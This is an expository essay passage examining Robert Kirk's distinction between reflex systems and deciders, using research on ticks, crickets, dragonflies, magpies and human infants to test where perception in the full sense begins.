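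If the road's warmth attracted the ticks, they were treating asphalt somewhat like an animal, the kind of mistake you would expect from a fixed response. But the study didn't isolate heat as the cause. Cutting off the foreleg tips also removes the sense of smell, and at one site, painting over the eyes kept ticks further from the road too. Stewart and colleagues saw no loss of activity after cutting off the tips, but when Carr and Salgado removed the organ, their ticks quested much less.

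### A tick that does nothing

Static electricity can bring a tick to its host without any response from the tick. England, Lihou and Robert (2023), in *Static electricity passively attracts ticks onto hosts*, put live nymphs of the European tick *Ixodes ricinus* on a metal plate, one at a time, with a small steel ball three millimetres above the plate. When they charged the ball to 750 volts, which is modest for an animal's fur, 15 of 20 ticks flew up to it, half of them in less than a second. None of the 20 ticks in the uncharged control trials did.

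The researchers then used freshly killed ticks, because a live one can cling to the plate, and the charge lifted those too. Positive and negative charges did not differ significantly in their effect. England and colleagues conclude that the ball's electric field pulls the charges inside the tick apart, so a host with either charge can attract it.

When one tick grabs a passing dog and another floats across a small gap on to its fur, only the first event belongs on the list of stimuli and responses, though an observer might describe both as ticks finding a host. Being lifted is useful to the tick and depends on the presence of an animal, but the tick does no more than a speck of dust would. Ticks might still turn out to sense electric fields and start questing because of them, which England and colleagues regard as possible but haven't shown.

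### The cricket and the robot

Kirk's other example of elaborate detection is the female cricket. Males sing in short bursts, and a female walks towards one of them, going round obstacles on the way. She can keep heading for the same male even while others of her species sing almost identical songs. Her behaviour can look as if she is listening to the singers, comparing them and picking one.

Kirk suggests a simpler explanation, drawing on a 1996 article by the robotics researcher Barbara Webb. The female has a resonating device that responds only to one pattern of sound. When the song comes from one side, it makes the legs on the other side work harder, which turns her towards it. If she turns too far, the sound comes from the opposite side and turns her back. On average, this brings her closer to the male.

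Webb tested this sort of explanation by building a small wheeled robot with two microphones for ears. A cricket's ears are connected by an air tube, so sound reaches each eardrum from inside the body as well as from outside. At the pitch of the song, the two sounds reinforce or cancel each other depending on where the singer is, so the ear nearer the singer responds more strongly. Webb reproduced this effect with an electronic circuit. The stronger signal made a simulated nerve cell on that side fire first, and the robot turned that way. The cell had to recover between bursts of sound, so a song with the wrong rhythm didn't steer the robot properly. The robot could find a loudspeaker playing the song without a separate part for recognising it. When two loudspeakers played the same song, it could still go to one of them.

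A working robot shows that a mechanism is sufficient for a task, but not that crickets have the same mechanism. It still removes one reason to think that the female must compare the males, since a cricket or a machine can end up with one of several singers without comparing them.

Kirk uses the cricket to show that even very complicated sensory processing doesn't change how the rest of the behaviour comes about. The sensory chamber in a tick's foreleg is remarkable, but if heat from the left simply causes the tick to walk left, it is still only reacting. We should therefore be careful about inferring a mind from sharp senses.

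We can't turn every animal into a pure reflex system just by calling most of its brain a front end, because the front end of a pure reflex system only sorts what is acting on the animal at that moment. We might describe a cat's pounce this way, by saying that its eyes and brain detect a very complicated stimulus, such as "mouse running for the hole by the shed", and that this stimulus causes a simple movement. But if the cat goes to the hole because it saw the mouse disappear there a minute ago, the present stimulus alone doesn't explain its behaviour. The cat is therefore not a pure reflex system, although this kind of memory is not enough to make it a decider.

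### Are real ticks pure reflex systems?

The tick probably isn't a simple reflex system on Kirk's strict definition, though he says it is "perhaps" one. That definition, R = f(S), requires the same stimulus to produce the same response whatever condition the animal is in. Carr and Salgado got a strong response to heat only from ticks that were already questing, so before each trial they shook the ticks' container and breathed on them. The ticks kept heading for the warm plate for minutes after the shaking stopped, so some internal state must have kept them responsive to heat. That would make the tick a triggered reflex system, like the lizard that runs for cover from a hawk.

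Hunger probably works in a similar way. Otálora-Luna and colleagues starved their ticks for two to five months to make them more likely to search for food, but didn't compare them with recently fed ticks, so their procedure isn't evidence of the effect. But a tick that has just finished a large meal doesn't immediately look for another host, even if one is nearby.

A questing tick slowly dries out, and it can climb down to the damp ground to absorb moisture from the air there rather than drink. Kröber and Guerin (1999), in *Ixodid ticks avoid contact with liquid water*, found that *Ixodes ricinus* avoids touching liquid water at every stage of its life. The same stem may therefore prompt a moist tick to climb up and a dry one to climb down. A switch that flips when the tick's body gets too dry would be enough to produce this behavior, though we could also describe the tick as weighing its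 need for blood against its need for water.

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated harmless stimulus, would also break the strict rule, because the tenth touch would have less effect than the first. But it wouldn't show that a tick decides anything. A cat's leg-withdrawal reflex habituates even when the spinal cord is cut off from the brain, so the cat as a whole can hardly be deciding to ignore the stimulus.

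Learning would be stronger evidence against the pure reflex description, since a pure reflex system by definition learns nothing. A tick that came to react to new triggers would belong to another of Kirk's types. Differences between individuals are weaker evidence. *Do ticks exhibit repeatable individual behaviors* examines whether ticks are all "automatons" through experiments on turning left or right, carbon dioxide, light and a repellent. Individual ticks behaved consistently in 2021 but not in 2022. Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that ticks had learnt or chosen anything, since two thermostats with different settings also differ consistently.

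So the tick is a poor example of Kirk's simplest reflex type but a reasonable candidate for one of the others. That is enough for his purposes, because he thinks no system of any of these types perceives in the full sense.

### Does a reaction already amount to perception?

The philosopher John Dilworth would say that the tick perceives the warm plate and that nothing important is missing. *The Reflexive Theory of Perception* (Dilworth, 2005) holds that an animal perceives something when that thing causes it to acquire a disposition, or readiness to behave in a certain way, directed towards the thing itself. The plate warms the hairs in the capsule, and this makes the tick ready to walk towards the plate. "Reflexive" means that the disposition is directed back at its cause, though Dilworth's definition also covers simple reflexes.

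Dilworth sets two conditions for perceiving an object in *A Naturalistic, Reflexive Dispositional Approach to Perception* (2005). The object must affect one of the animal's sensory mechanisms, and that mechanism must give the animal some disposition related to the object. He wants the concept to be simple enough to apply to any organism, even a single cell, and to suitable machines.

Dilworth has two main arguments. The first is that we can only tell that an animal has perceived something from what it does about it, so he thinks the simplest explanation is that perception consists in the dispositions we observe. The second is that information with no useful consequences couldn't help an organism survive, so evolution would not have favoured collecting it.

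Both arguments count against the view that perceiving is just taking in information, but Kirk also requires the information to make a difference to behaviour. He and Dilworth disagree about what kind of difference it must make. Dilworth's first argument also moves too quickly from evidence to definition. A rash may be our best evidence of measles without being what measles is.

Dilworth's account also seems to include too much. Sweating appears to meet both of his conditions, even in a sleeping man, because heat affects receptors in his body and these make him ready to cool himself. A fire sprinkler with a heat sensor would apparently perceive the fire. Dilworth could accept these results, since he wants a basic concept that applies to machines as well as animals. But he would then need another distinction to separate sweating from noticing the heat and opening a window, and it might look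 a lot like Kirk's.

The philosopher Colin McGinn also connects reflexes with perception, but he argues in the other direction. His undated essay *General Reactivity Theory* begins with the blink and the knee jerk. He says that each involves a stimulus, a receptor that detects it, a mechanism that generates a response, and the response itself. The response has to suit the stimulus, since it would be no use if a tap on the knee closed the eyelid. Lightning that scorches a tree is not a stimulus in McGinn's sense, because the scorching serves no purpose for the tree.

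McGinn then argues that seeing is itself a response of this kind, in which light striking the retina automatically produces the experience of a red object, much as a puff of air produces a blink. He extends the idea to beliefs, emotions and actions. This doesn't make every reflex a perception. McGinn says that the simple reflex arc lies outside consciousness, so he gives no reason to think that the tick sees or feels anything. He also allows one response to act as the stimulus for another, and some connections to be less fixed than a blink, so his model is broader than Kirk's reflex types and could cover deciders too.

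Kirk partly agrees with both of them by allowing for lower grades of perception, though he thinks the tick has only a "very low grade" of it, if any. His comparison of the tick to a piano follows from his criterion, but it makes the two sound more alike than they are. Kirk grants that an evolved reflex system has needs, and the tick's senses and responses help to meet them, whereas a piano's parts do nothing to serve the piano. Dilworth and McGinn are right that this kind of reaction belongs in its own category, between a piano key's response to being struck and a decision about what to do.

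## Conditioned and triggered reflexes: the dragonfly

The tick's list of reflexes is more or less fixed, but many animals change their behaviour with experience. Kirk describes three richer kinds of reflex system that keep some trace of the past. He denies that any of them perceives in the full sense, and he illustrates the most flexible kind with a dragonfly. Biologists have since learnt much about how dragonflies hunt and navigate, and not all of it fits his example.

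### New stimuli for old responses

A pure reflex system with acquired stimuli learns only by classical conditioning, as when a cat's mouth begins to water at the sound of a tin-opener. Kirk thinks nerve cells could produce this kind of learning simply by growing new connections.

A standard model of conditioning shows how little the animal needs to store. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that each pairing of the sound with the food changes the strength V of the association between them by

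ΔV = a(λ − V)

Here λ is the greatest strength the food can support, and a sets the speed of learning. If V starts at 0, λ is 1 and a is 0.3, the strength rises to 0.3, then 0.51, then about 0.66. The steps get smaller because λ − V, which measures how unexpected the food was, shrinks. The animal has stored a single number, with no record of when or where it heard the sound. The model also involves a kind of prediction, though a very simple device could do the calculation.

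In Kirk's view, the animal as a whole hasn't learnt anything in this case, because it can't use the information that has got into it. He says it has no more control over such changes than we have over our immune responses. After a vaccination, your body reacts faster to a virus, but you haven't found out anything about the virus. Kirk's view seems right for an animal that can only attach new stimuli to old responses. It fits a real cat less well, since a cat that hears the tin-opener may also run downstairs to the kitchen.

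### The lizard's switch

Kirk's example of a built-in triggered reflex system is a lizard that runs for cover from a hawk. Its response R depends on the stimulus S and on which set of reflexes m, feeding or hiding, is switched on at the time: R = f(S, m).

Kirk considers this kind of memory more significant in some ways than conditioning, because it concerns the state of the environment. A conditioned animal has only learned a new behaviour, whereas the lizard's switch registers that a predator is nearby. But the switch has only two positions, so it doesn't record how large the hawk was or which way it was flying, and the lizard can use it only for hiding. If the lizard sees a hole and a bush at the same time, it may run towards whichever affects its eyes more strongly. Kirk denies that the lizard acts on the information, because it never chooses what to do.

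The switch can also respond to conditions inside the body, such as low blood sugar. Kirk sees no reason to think that such a lizard feels hungry. By definition, the low blood sugar switches on the feeding reflexes by itself, so a feeling of hunger would play no part in causing them. This argument works only if the feeling is distinct from the bodily state. Someone who thinks that hunger is such a state could reply that it does affect behaviour, because it operates the switch.

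### The dragonfly's perch

In a triggered reflex system with acquired conditions, experience can change what triggers the reflex. Kirk takes his example from a guide to dragonflies, which reports that they can spot prey 20 to 40 metres away. A male *Calopteryx*, strictly a damselfly, defends a territory with several perches but has one favourite, from which he hunts and drives off other males.

A male dragonfly doesn't hatch knowing the way to his favourite twig, so he must have learnt it. Kirk suggests that he has a built-in set of perching reflexes that at first responds to perches in general. With experience, only the sight of one particular twig or stone triggers it, and later a different perch may become the trigger. Similarly, a set of escape reflexes that originally responded to one pattern of light might come to respond to others the animal has met in encounters with predators.

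Kirk calls this genuine learning, since it ties the animal to individual things in its surroundings. The animal stores a link between a particular sight and a set of reflexes. But once the sight of the twig has switched on the perching reflexes, landing follows automatically, and nothing inside the animal amounts to even sketchily considering another perch. Information can't come in without automatically causing something to happen.

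This explains how a male lands on his twig once he can see it, but not how he gets back from a place where he can't. He might follow a series of landmarks, each triggering a turn towards the next. Kirk doesn't work this out, and it is the part of the example that most needs evidence.

### Why one reflex may not feed another

Kirk's rule against cascading, his term for chains of reflexes, also forbids the output of one reflex from acting as a condition for another. Only one set of reflexes is active at a time, and a stimulus causes whatever response that set contains for it.

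Without the rule, two reflexes, A and B, could suppress each other, so that each is active unless the other is. A brief stimulus that silenced A would let B start, and B would then keep A silent after the stimulus ended. The pair would have stored one bit of information, and engineers build computer memory from similar pairs. They can also build any logical operation from copies of one component that is active except when two signals reach it together. Reflexes that worked like this component could use the stored bits to determine what happens next.

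Twenty such pairs can hold 2²⁰ different combinations, or just over a million. With enough memory and the right connections, the animal could run any program that a computer of the same size could run. Calling it a reflex system would then explain almost nothing about its behaviour, because the same description would fit a chess program.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks. Running from a hawk uses up sugar, and low blood sugar switches on the lizard's feeding reflexes, so one set of reflexes does influence another through the body. The switch could also be more powerful than Kirk intends. Suppose one hawk moved the lizard from set 1 to set 2, and another hawk moved it from set 2 to set 3. The lizard would then be counting hawks, though no reflex had fed another. In principle it could match the twenty pairs this way, but it would need a separate set of reflexes for every state of its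 memory, which would take over a million sets. To keep his types simple, Kirk needs triggers that have the same effect whichever set is already active.

### When the escape flight fails

Learning new triggers for a response doesn't help an animal if the response itself has stopped working. Kirk imagines a dragonfly that escapes from birds with a built-in, zigzagging downward flight. It can learn to begin this flight when it sees something new, but it will go on making the same turns even if some birds learn to anticipate them. A dragonfly that noticed the bird closing in and changed course would have a better chance. Natural selection might eventually give the whole species a different escape flight, but only after the birds had eaten many dragonflies.

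Kirk thinks new responses are much harder to acquire than new triggers. The environment supplies a new stimulus, which the animal only has to associate with something it already does, but a new response has to come from the animal itself. Random changes could be disastrous. For example, an aquatic animal that normally dives when the water suddenly warms might instead attack whatever came near it. Even a small change is useful to an individual animal only if it can tell whether the change is working, which requires the monitoring that Kirk expects of deciders.

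### How dragonflies intercept their prey

Kirk's escape flight is a made-up example, and he says only that reflexes "perhaps" explain much of what dragonflies do. The best evidence comes from hunting. Matteo Mischiati and colleagues (2015) studied how dragonflies catch insects in mid-air, a chase that takes about half a second. According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose laboratory did the work, the researchers attached reflective markers to the dragonflies and recorded them with a high-speed camera. The dragonflies chased either fruit flies or a bead moved with pulleys.

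The dragonflies turned to line up with the prey's path even when the prey hadn't changed course. These turns didn't fit the simple rule that scientists had thought might explain such chases, in which the hunter keeps its prey at a constant angle, as a guided missile does, and corrects its course when the angle changes. The turns should have swept the prey's image across their eyes, but the dragonflies moved their heads in a way that kept it almost still.

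In a single plane, the head must turn on the neck by Δh = Δp − Δb, where Δp is the change in the direction of the prey and Δb is the turn of the body. If the body turns 30° to the right while the prey drifts 5° to the right, the head must turn 25° to the left. The dragonflies took about 47 milliseconds to react to a turn by the prey, but their heads compensated for their bodies' turns within about 4 milliseconds. If a body turned at 500° a second, the image would slip by more than 23° in 47 milliseconds, so a dragonfly that corrected the slip only after seeing it would be far too slow.

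Mischiati and colleagues conclude that dragonflies have internal models, processes in the nervous system that represent how the body and the prey move. A forward model predicts the effects of a movement, and an inverse model determines which movement will have a desired effect. The dragonfly's eyes then only have to detect what the models did not predict, such as a sudden swerve by the prey.

Catching prey does not by itself show that a dragonfly predicts the prey's movement. According to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, a 2016 review, perching dragonflies catch 83% to 97% of the prey they pursue, but their flight paths fit several guidance rules equally well. In *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) found that a simple rule accounts for the chases of a robber fly and a killer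 fly. The fly turns at a fixed multiple of the rate at which the direction to its prey is changing. If the multiple is 3 and the direction changes by 10° a second, the fly turns by 30° a second. It can follow this rule without predicting where the prey is going. The case for prediction in dragonflies therefore depends mainly on the timing of their head movements.

Dragonflies are also selective about what they chase. Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, showed nine perched dragonflies a moving bead in 165 trials. The dragonflies stayed put in 61 trials, broke off the chase in 65 and succeeded in 39, meaning they came within three centimetres of the bead. Before taking off, they usually turned their heads towards the bead and followed it for about 300 milliseconds. They favoured beads with certain combinations of apparent size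 and speed, and timed their take-off to when the bead would pass overhead. At take-off, their gaze was off target by an average of 3.8° in successful chases and 8.8° in chases they broke off.

A real dragonfly adjusts its flight when its prey swerves, and gives up some chases long before the end. This is close to what Kirk's imagined dragonfly can't do, but not quite the same. If we describe the response as "steer to keep the prey overhead", the dragonfly makes the same response throughout, and only the stimulus changes. Giving up could be another fixed reaction, triggered when the prey drifts too far from the centre of the dragonfly's gaze. Nobody has shown that a dragonfly switches to another way of hunting when this one stops working.

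### Prediction in a nerve cell

A dragonfly hunting in a swarm of insects has to stay with one of them. Wiederman and O'Carroll (2013), in *Selective attention in an insect visual neuron*, recorded from a nerve cell that responds to small moving targets. When they showed two targets at once, the cell responded as it would have to one of them alone. That target was not always the one that produced the stronger response by itself. A model in which the targets compete accounted for 83% of the variation in the cell's responses. *A Target-Detecting Visual Neuron in the Dragonfly Locks on to Selectively Attended Targets* (2019) reports ways to bias which target the cell responds to.

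The same cell also seems to anticipate where a target is going. In *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision* (2017), Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues moved a small black square along a path on a screen, then briefly showed a square at one of 100 places. In nine dragonflies, the cell responded over 50% more strongly than usual to a square just ahead of where the path had ended, and up to 50% less strongly to one in the surrounding area.

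When the square vanished for 300 milliseconds, the region of stronger response spread forwards, as if the square had kept moving out of sight. In another test, on eight dragonflies, the square moved at 40° a second and vanished for 300 or 500 milliseconds, long enough to have travelled 12° or 20°. After each pause, the cell responded more strongly at the matching distance ahead than it did without a pause. The effect could also pass from one side of the brain to the other.

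Wiederman and colleagues had immobilised their dragonflies, so the cell made its predictions in animals that couldn't chase anything. *Preattentive facilitation of target trajectories in a dragonfly visual neuron* reports that both targets in a pair get this boost, including the one that loses the competition, so prediction seems to begin before the cell has selected a target. *Understanding the mechanism of facilitation in hoverfly TSDNs* (2025) reports that a very simple model circuit could account for a similar effect in hoverflies, so a boost of this general kind doesn't require elaborate machinery.

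A single cell of this kind couldn't steer the chase on its own. Fabian, O'Carroll and Wiederman (2023), in *Sparse spike trains and the limitation of rate codes underlying rapid behaviours*, counted the cell's electrical pulses during the 47 milliseconds in which a dragonfly reacts to its prey. The cell fired two or more pulses in only 53% of trials with a target, and it fired two in 5% of equally long periods without one. If two pulses were enough to set off a reaction, the dragonfly would have a false alarm about every 940 milliseconds (47 ÷ 0.05). The dragonfly probably combines signals from many cells, but researchers have identified only a few of them. "Selective attention" in this one cell is therefore weak evidence about what the dragonfly as a whole attends to.

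### Learning a territory

Studies of territories bear more directly on Kirk's example. *Spatial Learning in Dragonflies* argues that adults must learn where they breed, feed, roost and warm up, as well as the routes between these places, which are often far apart. A simple list of landmarks may not be enough for learning routes, because a dragonfly may need to turn left at a tree on the way to the pond and right at the same tree on the way to a roost. Kirk's reflex types can still account for this, since one set of reflexes might link the tree to a left turn during the day and another to a right turn in the evening.

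Male eastern amberwings, small North American dragonflies, defend egg-laying sites by day and leave the pond in the evening. *Factors affecting site fidelity in a territorial animal, Perithemis tenera* reports that males returned to exactly the same site 32.5% of the time and to within three metres of it 62.3%. They were more likely to return if they had mated there the day before, if the site was relatively good, or if they were older.

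A male that returns to a site after mating there might be weighing up his prospects, or the mating might have strengthened the link between the sight of that place and his territorial reflexes, much as food strengthens an association in conditioning. The association between mating and returning doesn't prove that mating causes the return, since a good site might both attract females and bring the male back. The benefit of returning is also unclear. *Possible settlement benefits related to site fidelity for the territorial dragonfly* (2005) found that amberwings didn't establish themselves any earlier in the day when they returned to an old territory than when they moved to a new one.

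Individual landmarks seem to matter to black saddlebags, another North American species. Switzer and Lojewski (2014), in *The role of landmarks in territory maintenance by the black saddlebags dragonfly*, tested whether males line up the edges of their territories with conspicuous objects. Lojewski's thesis of the same title (2014) reports that males that used a landmark turned back within a narrower range of places than males that didn't. Some males ignored the landmarks, and using one didn't clearly reduce the effort of defending a territory. A landmark that makes a patrolling male turn round is almost exactly what Kirk means by an acquired condition. These studies therefore support his description of how dragonflies learn places, though they don't rule out something more sophisticated.

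### Does the dragonfly use its predictions?

Predictions can guide an animal's whole body without being available to the animal. When you pick up a cup of coffee, your brain relies on internal models of your arm and of the cup's weight. You have no access to these models, and they don't help you decide whether you want coffee. They resemble the signals that keep a cat balanced on a fence in this way. So internal models alone don't show that dragonflies perceive in the full sense.

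Yet the dragonfly seems to meet Kirk's one-sentence definition, which requires an animal to use information to initiate, monitor and control its behaviour. It starts a chase when the prey is in the right position, detects when its gaze has drifted off the prey, and controls its flight accordingly. To exclude it, Kirk has to rely on his further requirement that the animal choose between courses of action in the light of its goals, so the definition can't settle the case without his full account of deciders.

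The steering system also breaks the rule against cascading. To compensate for a turn before its eyes detect any slip, the dragonfly must control its head using the command that produced the turn, or something very like it, so the output of one process serves as an input to another. If Mischiati and colleagues are right, a hunting dragonfly is not a reflex system of any of Kirk's types, even if it learns its perches in the way he suggests.

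Kirk allows for systems that have some central control of their behaviour but are not deciders, and on present evidence the dragonfly fits best among them. This conclusion is tentative, partly because it combines findings from different species. The steering experiments used common whitetails, the work on nerve cells mostly used an Australian species, and the territory studies used other species.

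A better test would be whether a dragonfly can combine things it has learnt separately. Suppose a male has learnt that prey gathers at the east end of a pond and, on other days, that a bird hunts along the direct route there. If he took a new route behind the reeds the first time both facts mattered, an acquired trigger could hardly explain it, because he would have had no chance to acquire one for that route. Several such results would be good evidence that he was a decider. Another test would use a bead that always escaped the usual approach from below. If the dragonfly began to ambush the bead from a different perch, it would be replacing a failed response, which Kirk's imagined dragonfly can't do. If it only turned faster, it might just be adjusting its steering.

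### Open-ended learning as the dividing line

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka use *unlimited associative learning* as a marker for when the simplest forms of consciousness evolved. "Unlimited" means open-ended. Even if an animal could detect only 30 features, each present or absent, there would be over a billion possible combinations, far more than it could meet in its lifetime. An animal with this capacity can learn the value of combinations that neither it nor its ancestors have met, and can build further learning on the result.

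They look for several abilities together:

- The animal can learn about a new combination of features, such as a blue light with a high tone, as distinct from the light or the tone alone.
- It can link two events with a gap between them, so that it must retain a trace of the first.
- It can build one association on another, so that a sound that predicts a light comes to matter because the light predicts food.
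- It can revise the value of what it has learnt, for example by responding less to the light after the food has made it ill.
- It can learn new actions from their results, and not only new signals for old ones.

Ginsburg and Jablonka treat learning of this kind as a marker of consciousness, not as consciousness itself. They use it as a marker because they think an animal needs a group of capacities to do it, including selective attention, memory, a way of evaluating things and some distinction between itself and the world. They find good evidence of this learning in most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their close relatives.

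Kirk's reflex systems could have some of these abilities. A complex front end could detect a new combination of light and tone, and a sound could come to trigger a response that a light already triggers. But none of his reflex types could produce new actions. Nor could they revise the value of food if the light is linked directly to the response, because making the animal ill would not change that link. An animal with all the abilities on the list would therefore not be one of Kirk's reflex systems, but he would still ask whether it compares courses of action.

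| Case | Kirk | Ginsburg and Jablonka |
|---|---|---|
| An animal that only attaches new stimuli to built-in responses | A low grade of perception at most | Limited associative learning, which is not a marker of consciousness |
| An animal that weighs alternatives but can learn only a few kinds of association | Perception in the full sense | No marker, though it might still be conscious |
| An animal with open-ended learning that never weighs alternatives | Not perception in the full sense | Evidence of consciousness |
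| The dragonfly | Probably neither a reflex system nor a decider | Open until someone tests its learning |

Ginsburg and Jablonka might deny that the third animal could exist, since they think open-ended learning requires an animal to compare the values of things. If they are right, their marker could also serve as evidence for Kirk's kind of perception, but its absence would be weaker evidence that an animal lacks it. A dragonfly may live for only a few weeks as a flying adult, with little time to benefit from open-ended learning. It could still have to choose between chasing a fly and driving off a rival, and Kirk's question is how it makes that choice.

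## Deciders: systems that choose what to do

The imagined dragonfly can't improve its zigzag dive, however often birds anticipate it. Kirk thinks an animal able to make such improvements would no longer be a reflex system and would be on the way to being a decider.

### Trying something new

A new response has to come from the animal itself, and the simplest source would be chance. Suppose the fixed dive saves a dragonfly in 6 chases out of 10. A mutation then makes the insect pick at random among five escape flights. One works 9 times out of 10, and each of the other four works 4 times out of 10. Its average chance of escaping is now (0.9 + 4 × 0.4) ÷ 5 = 0.5, which is worse than with the fixed dive, even though one of the flights is better. The dragonfly gains only if it can tell which flight works best and keeps using it, which raises its chance of escaping towards 0.9.

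Even then, it has to survive its bad attempts. Kirk's better dragonfly avoids this difficulty by correcting itself in mid-flight. To do so, it has to perceive its own behaviour, or at least its effects, and adjust what it does to suit its goals. Kirk calls this a "highly significant watershed", though he doesn't think evolution crossed it in a single step. He expects many different kinds of internal structure could make this possible.

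But monitoring can be very simple. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs and now and then tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food around it is rising. So a single cell varies its behaviour at random, detects whether things are improving, and carries on if they are. Few people would say that it decides where to swim, so Kirk needs to explain what else a decider has.

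### Six capacities and one magpie

Kirk's explanation is the basic package, the six linked capacities he lists on page 89. He illustrates several of them with a magpie that sees an egg-shaped object and then hears what might be a man approaching. The table extends his example to all six.

| Capacity | What it might come to in the magpie |
|---|---|
| Initiate and control its behaviour on the basis of incoming and retained information that it can use | It lunges for the object, and gives up if the man gets too close. |
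| Acquire and retain information about its environment | It still has the object's position after turning its head towards the noise. |
| Interpret information | It takes the object for an egg and not a pebble, and the noise for a person. |
| Assess its situation | It registers that there is food within reach and danger a few yards away. |
| Choose between courses of action on the basis of retained and incoming information | It can grab the egg or fly off at once. |
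| Have goals | It is after food, and it is also trying to stay out of the man's reach. |

None of this has to be elaborate. Interpretation and assessment are distinct, though easily confused. The bird interprets the noise when it takes the noise for a man. It assesses its situation when it combines information about the man, the egg, the distance to each and its own goal.

Real magpies do something similar. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2013), in *Direct Look from a Predator Shortens the Risk-Assessment Time by Prey*, studied 13 magpies on a university campus in Seoul. Two students started about 15 metres away and walked along a path towards a bird feeding about 1.5 metres from the path. In 28 trials they stared at the bird and in 27 they looked elsewhere. The researchers measured how long the magpie took after raising its head to fly off, hop or walk away, or go back to feeding.

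The magpies flew off more often when the students stared at them. They also responded sooner, whether they flew or went back to feeding. Lee and colleagues found no difference in response speed between the birds that fled and those that ignored the students. If a stare only frightened magpies, one would expect the birds that fled to respond faster. The researchers conclude that a stare gives the bird extra information about what the person is going to do, which helps it decide whether to flee or go back to feeding.

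We would expect an animal that assesses its situation to pause and then take one of several actions, but a much simpler mechanism could produce the same behavior. The bird's brain might keep two running totals, one of signs of danger and one of signs of safety, and whichever reached its limit first would trigger a fixed response. A stare makes the signs clearer, so either total would reach its limit sooner. The experiment also didn't vary what the magpie stood to gain by staying. *Social environment predicts alarm calling in Eurasian magpies* comes a little closer to showing assessment in Kirk's sense. In trials in the Netherlands, how closely magpies approached a model animal depended on the kind of threat in combination with the birds' social setting. This is evidence that magpies combine different kinds of information, although a separate trigger for each combination could have the same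 effect.

### Goals and needs

An organism's needs are whatever it must have to survive and reproduce. A goal is something the organism is trying to bring about, and to pursue it the organism has to retain some information about what it is aiming at. A tick needs blood, but if it is a reflex system, it doesn't aim at getting blood. Similarly, sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone could set out to get it. People can also pursue things they don't need, as a gambler may when he chases a jackpot.

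Kirk argues that choice requires goals, since without them a creature would have no motive for taking one course of action over another. He mentions Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical puzzle that starves because it cannot choose between two equally good piles of hay. A device in the donkey's brain that picked a pile at random would save its life, but Kirk says that picking at random is the opposite of choosing.

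It is hard to tell an animal's goals from its needs by watching it. Kirk quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", but a tick that walks towards a warm plate also looks as if it is trying to get something. The remark helps only if trying includes using other means when one fails, and stopping when something else matters more. An engineer might say that a thermostat that stops heating at 20 °C has that temperature as its goal, but the thermostat has nothing to weigh the temperature against. Goals are easiest to recognise when they conflict, which may be why the animals in Kirk's examples so often face two things at once, such as an egg and a man, or a strawberry and a cat.

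### Does each capacity bring the others with it?

Kirk thinks the six capacities belong together. His argument starts from control:

1. To control its behaviour, an animal must be able to tell what difference the behaviour is making to its environment.
2. It must therefore acquire information about its environment and retain it for use.
3. To use stored information, it must interpret what comes in and assess its situation.
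4. An animal that can control its behaviour and has assessed its situation must be able to choose between courses of action.
5. Choosing requires goals.

A system that has control therefore has the other five capacities too. Kirk then argues that a system with any of the five also has control. An animal with information it can use can guide its behaviour by that information, and an animal with goals can control its behaviour in pursuit of them. If all this is right, a system has either all six capacities or none.

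The step from control to choice is the weakest. A heat-seeking missile detects how far off course it is, turns, and detects the result of the turn, but it only ever homes in on heat. It seems to have control without choice. Kirk could reply that the missile doesn't control *its own* behaviour in the sense he means. But then he has included choice in the meaning of "control", so the argument can't also show that control leads to choice. The steps back to control have a similar weakness, because they rely on the phrase "information that it can use". The argument is better as an account of how these concepts fit together than as a proof that the capacities never occur separately in nature.

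Kirk once thought that a system could not have some of the six capacities without having them all. He now points out that each comes in degrees, and he accepts that a system may have some of them, in some sense, without the rest. He also denies that deciders form a natural kind, a group whose members share an underlying nature, as samples of gold do. He compares being a decider with walking on two legs, which many unrelated species and some machines do. The six capacities make a useful group because perception and choice help animals survive, and because our everyday psychological concepts pick them out.

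Kirk still insists on integration. The interpretation, assessment and decision-making inside a system must be connected in a way that makes them the system's own activities. A house might have a burglar alarm that can tell a cat from a person, heating that keeps the rooms at 20 °C, and a washing machine that waits until electricity is cheapest. The alarm interprets information, the heating has a kind of goal, and the washing machine selects between options. But the house itself decides nothing, because what the alarm detects makes no difference to what the washing machine does. If an electrician connected the two so that the washing machine waited whenever the alarm detected a burglar, the house would have one more rule but still wouldn't be assessing its situation. Integration therefore takes more than wiring the parts together, and Kirk finds it hard to say exactly what more it takes.

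### How a baby gains control of its eyes

Human babies show how gradually these capacities can develop. They start learning before birth. According to a 1997 article by P. G. Hepper, which Kirk cites, newborns prefer their mother's voice as it sounded in the womb. Babies whose mothers had watched the soap opera *Neighbours* while pregnant preferred its theme tune to unfamiliar tunes. Kirk thinks this kind of learning could consist of acquiring new stimuli or new triggers for built-in responses, and he points out that tadpoles learn smells before they hatch. He says what a foetus picks up is at best information for the baby it will become.

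Kirk may be too quick here. In some experiments, newborns can switch on a recording by sucking in a particular rhythm. A baby that changes its sucking to hear a voice has changed a response because of its result, which none of Kirk's reflex types can do. But this wouldn't make the baby a decider, just as tumbling doesn't make the bacterium one.

Kirk's main evidence that newborns lack control is how their eyes move. A reflex makes a baby's eyes follow any passing object. Kirk says the baby can override this reflex, and attend to one thing without being distracted by another, only after a spurt of brain growth at around ten weeks. He says this evidence suggests but doesn't prove that a newborn is no more than a triggered reflex system with acquired conditions.

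Kirk emphasises distraction, but more recent research gives a different picture. *Early Visual Attention in Preterm and Fullterm Infants* reports that babies can already detect a target and move their eyes to it at around the normal time of birth. Between about one and three months, however, their most noticeable difficulty is looking away from something in the middle of their view when something else appears at the edge, which researchers call "sticky fixation". Both difficulties support Kirk's basic point, since in either case the object controls the baby's gaze.

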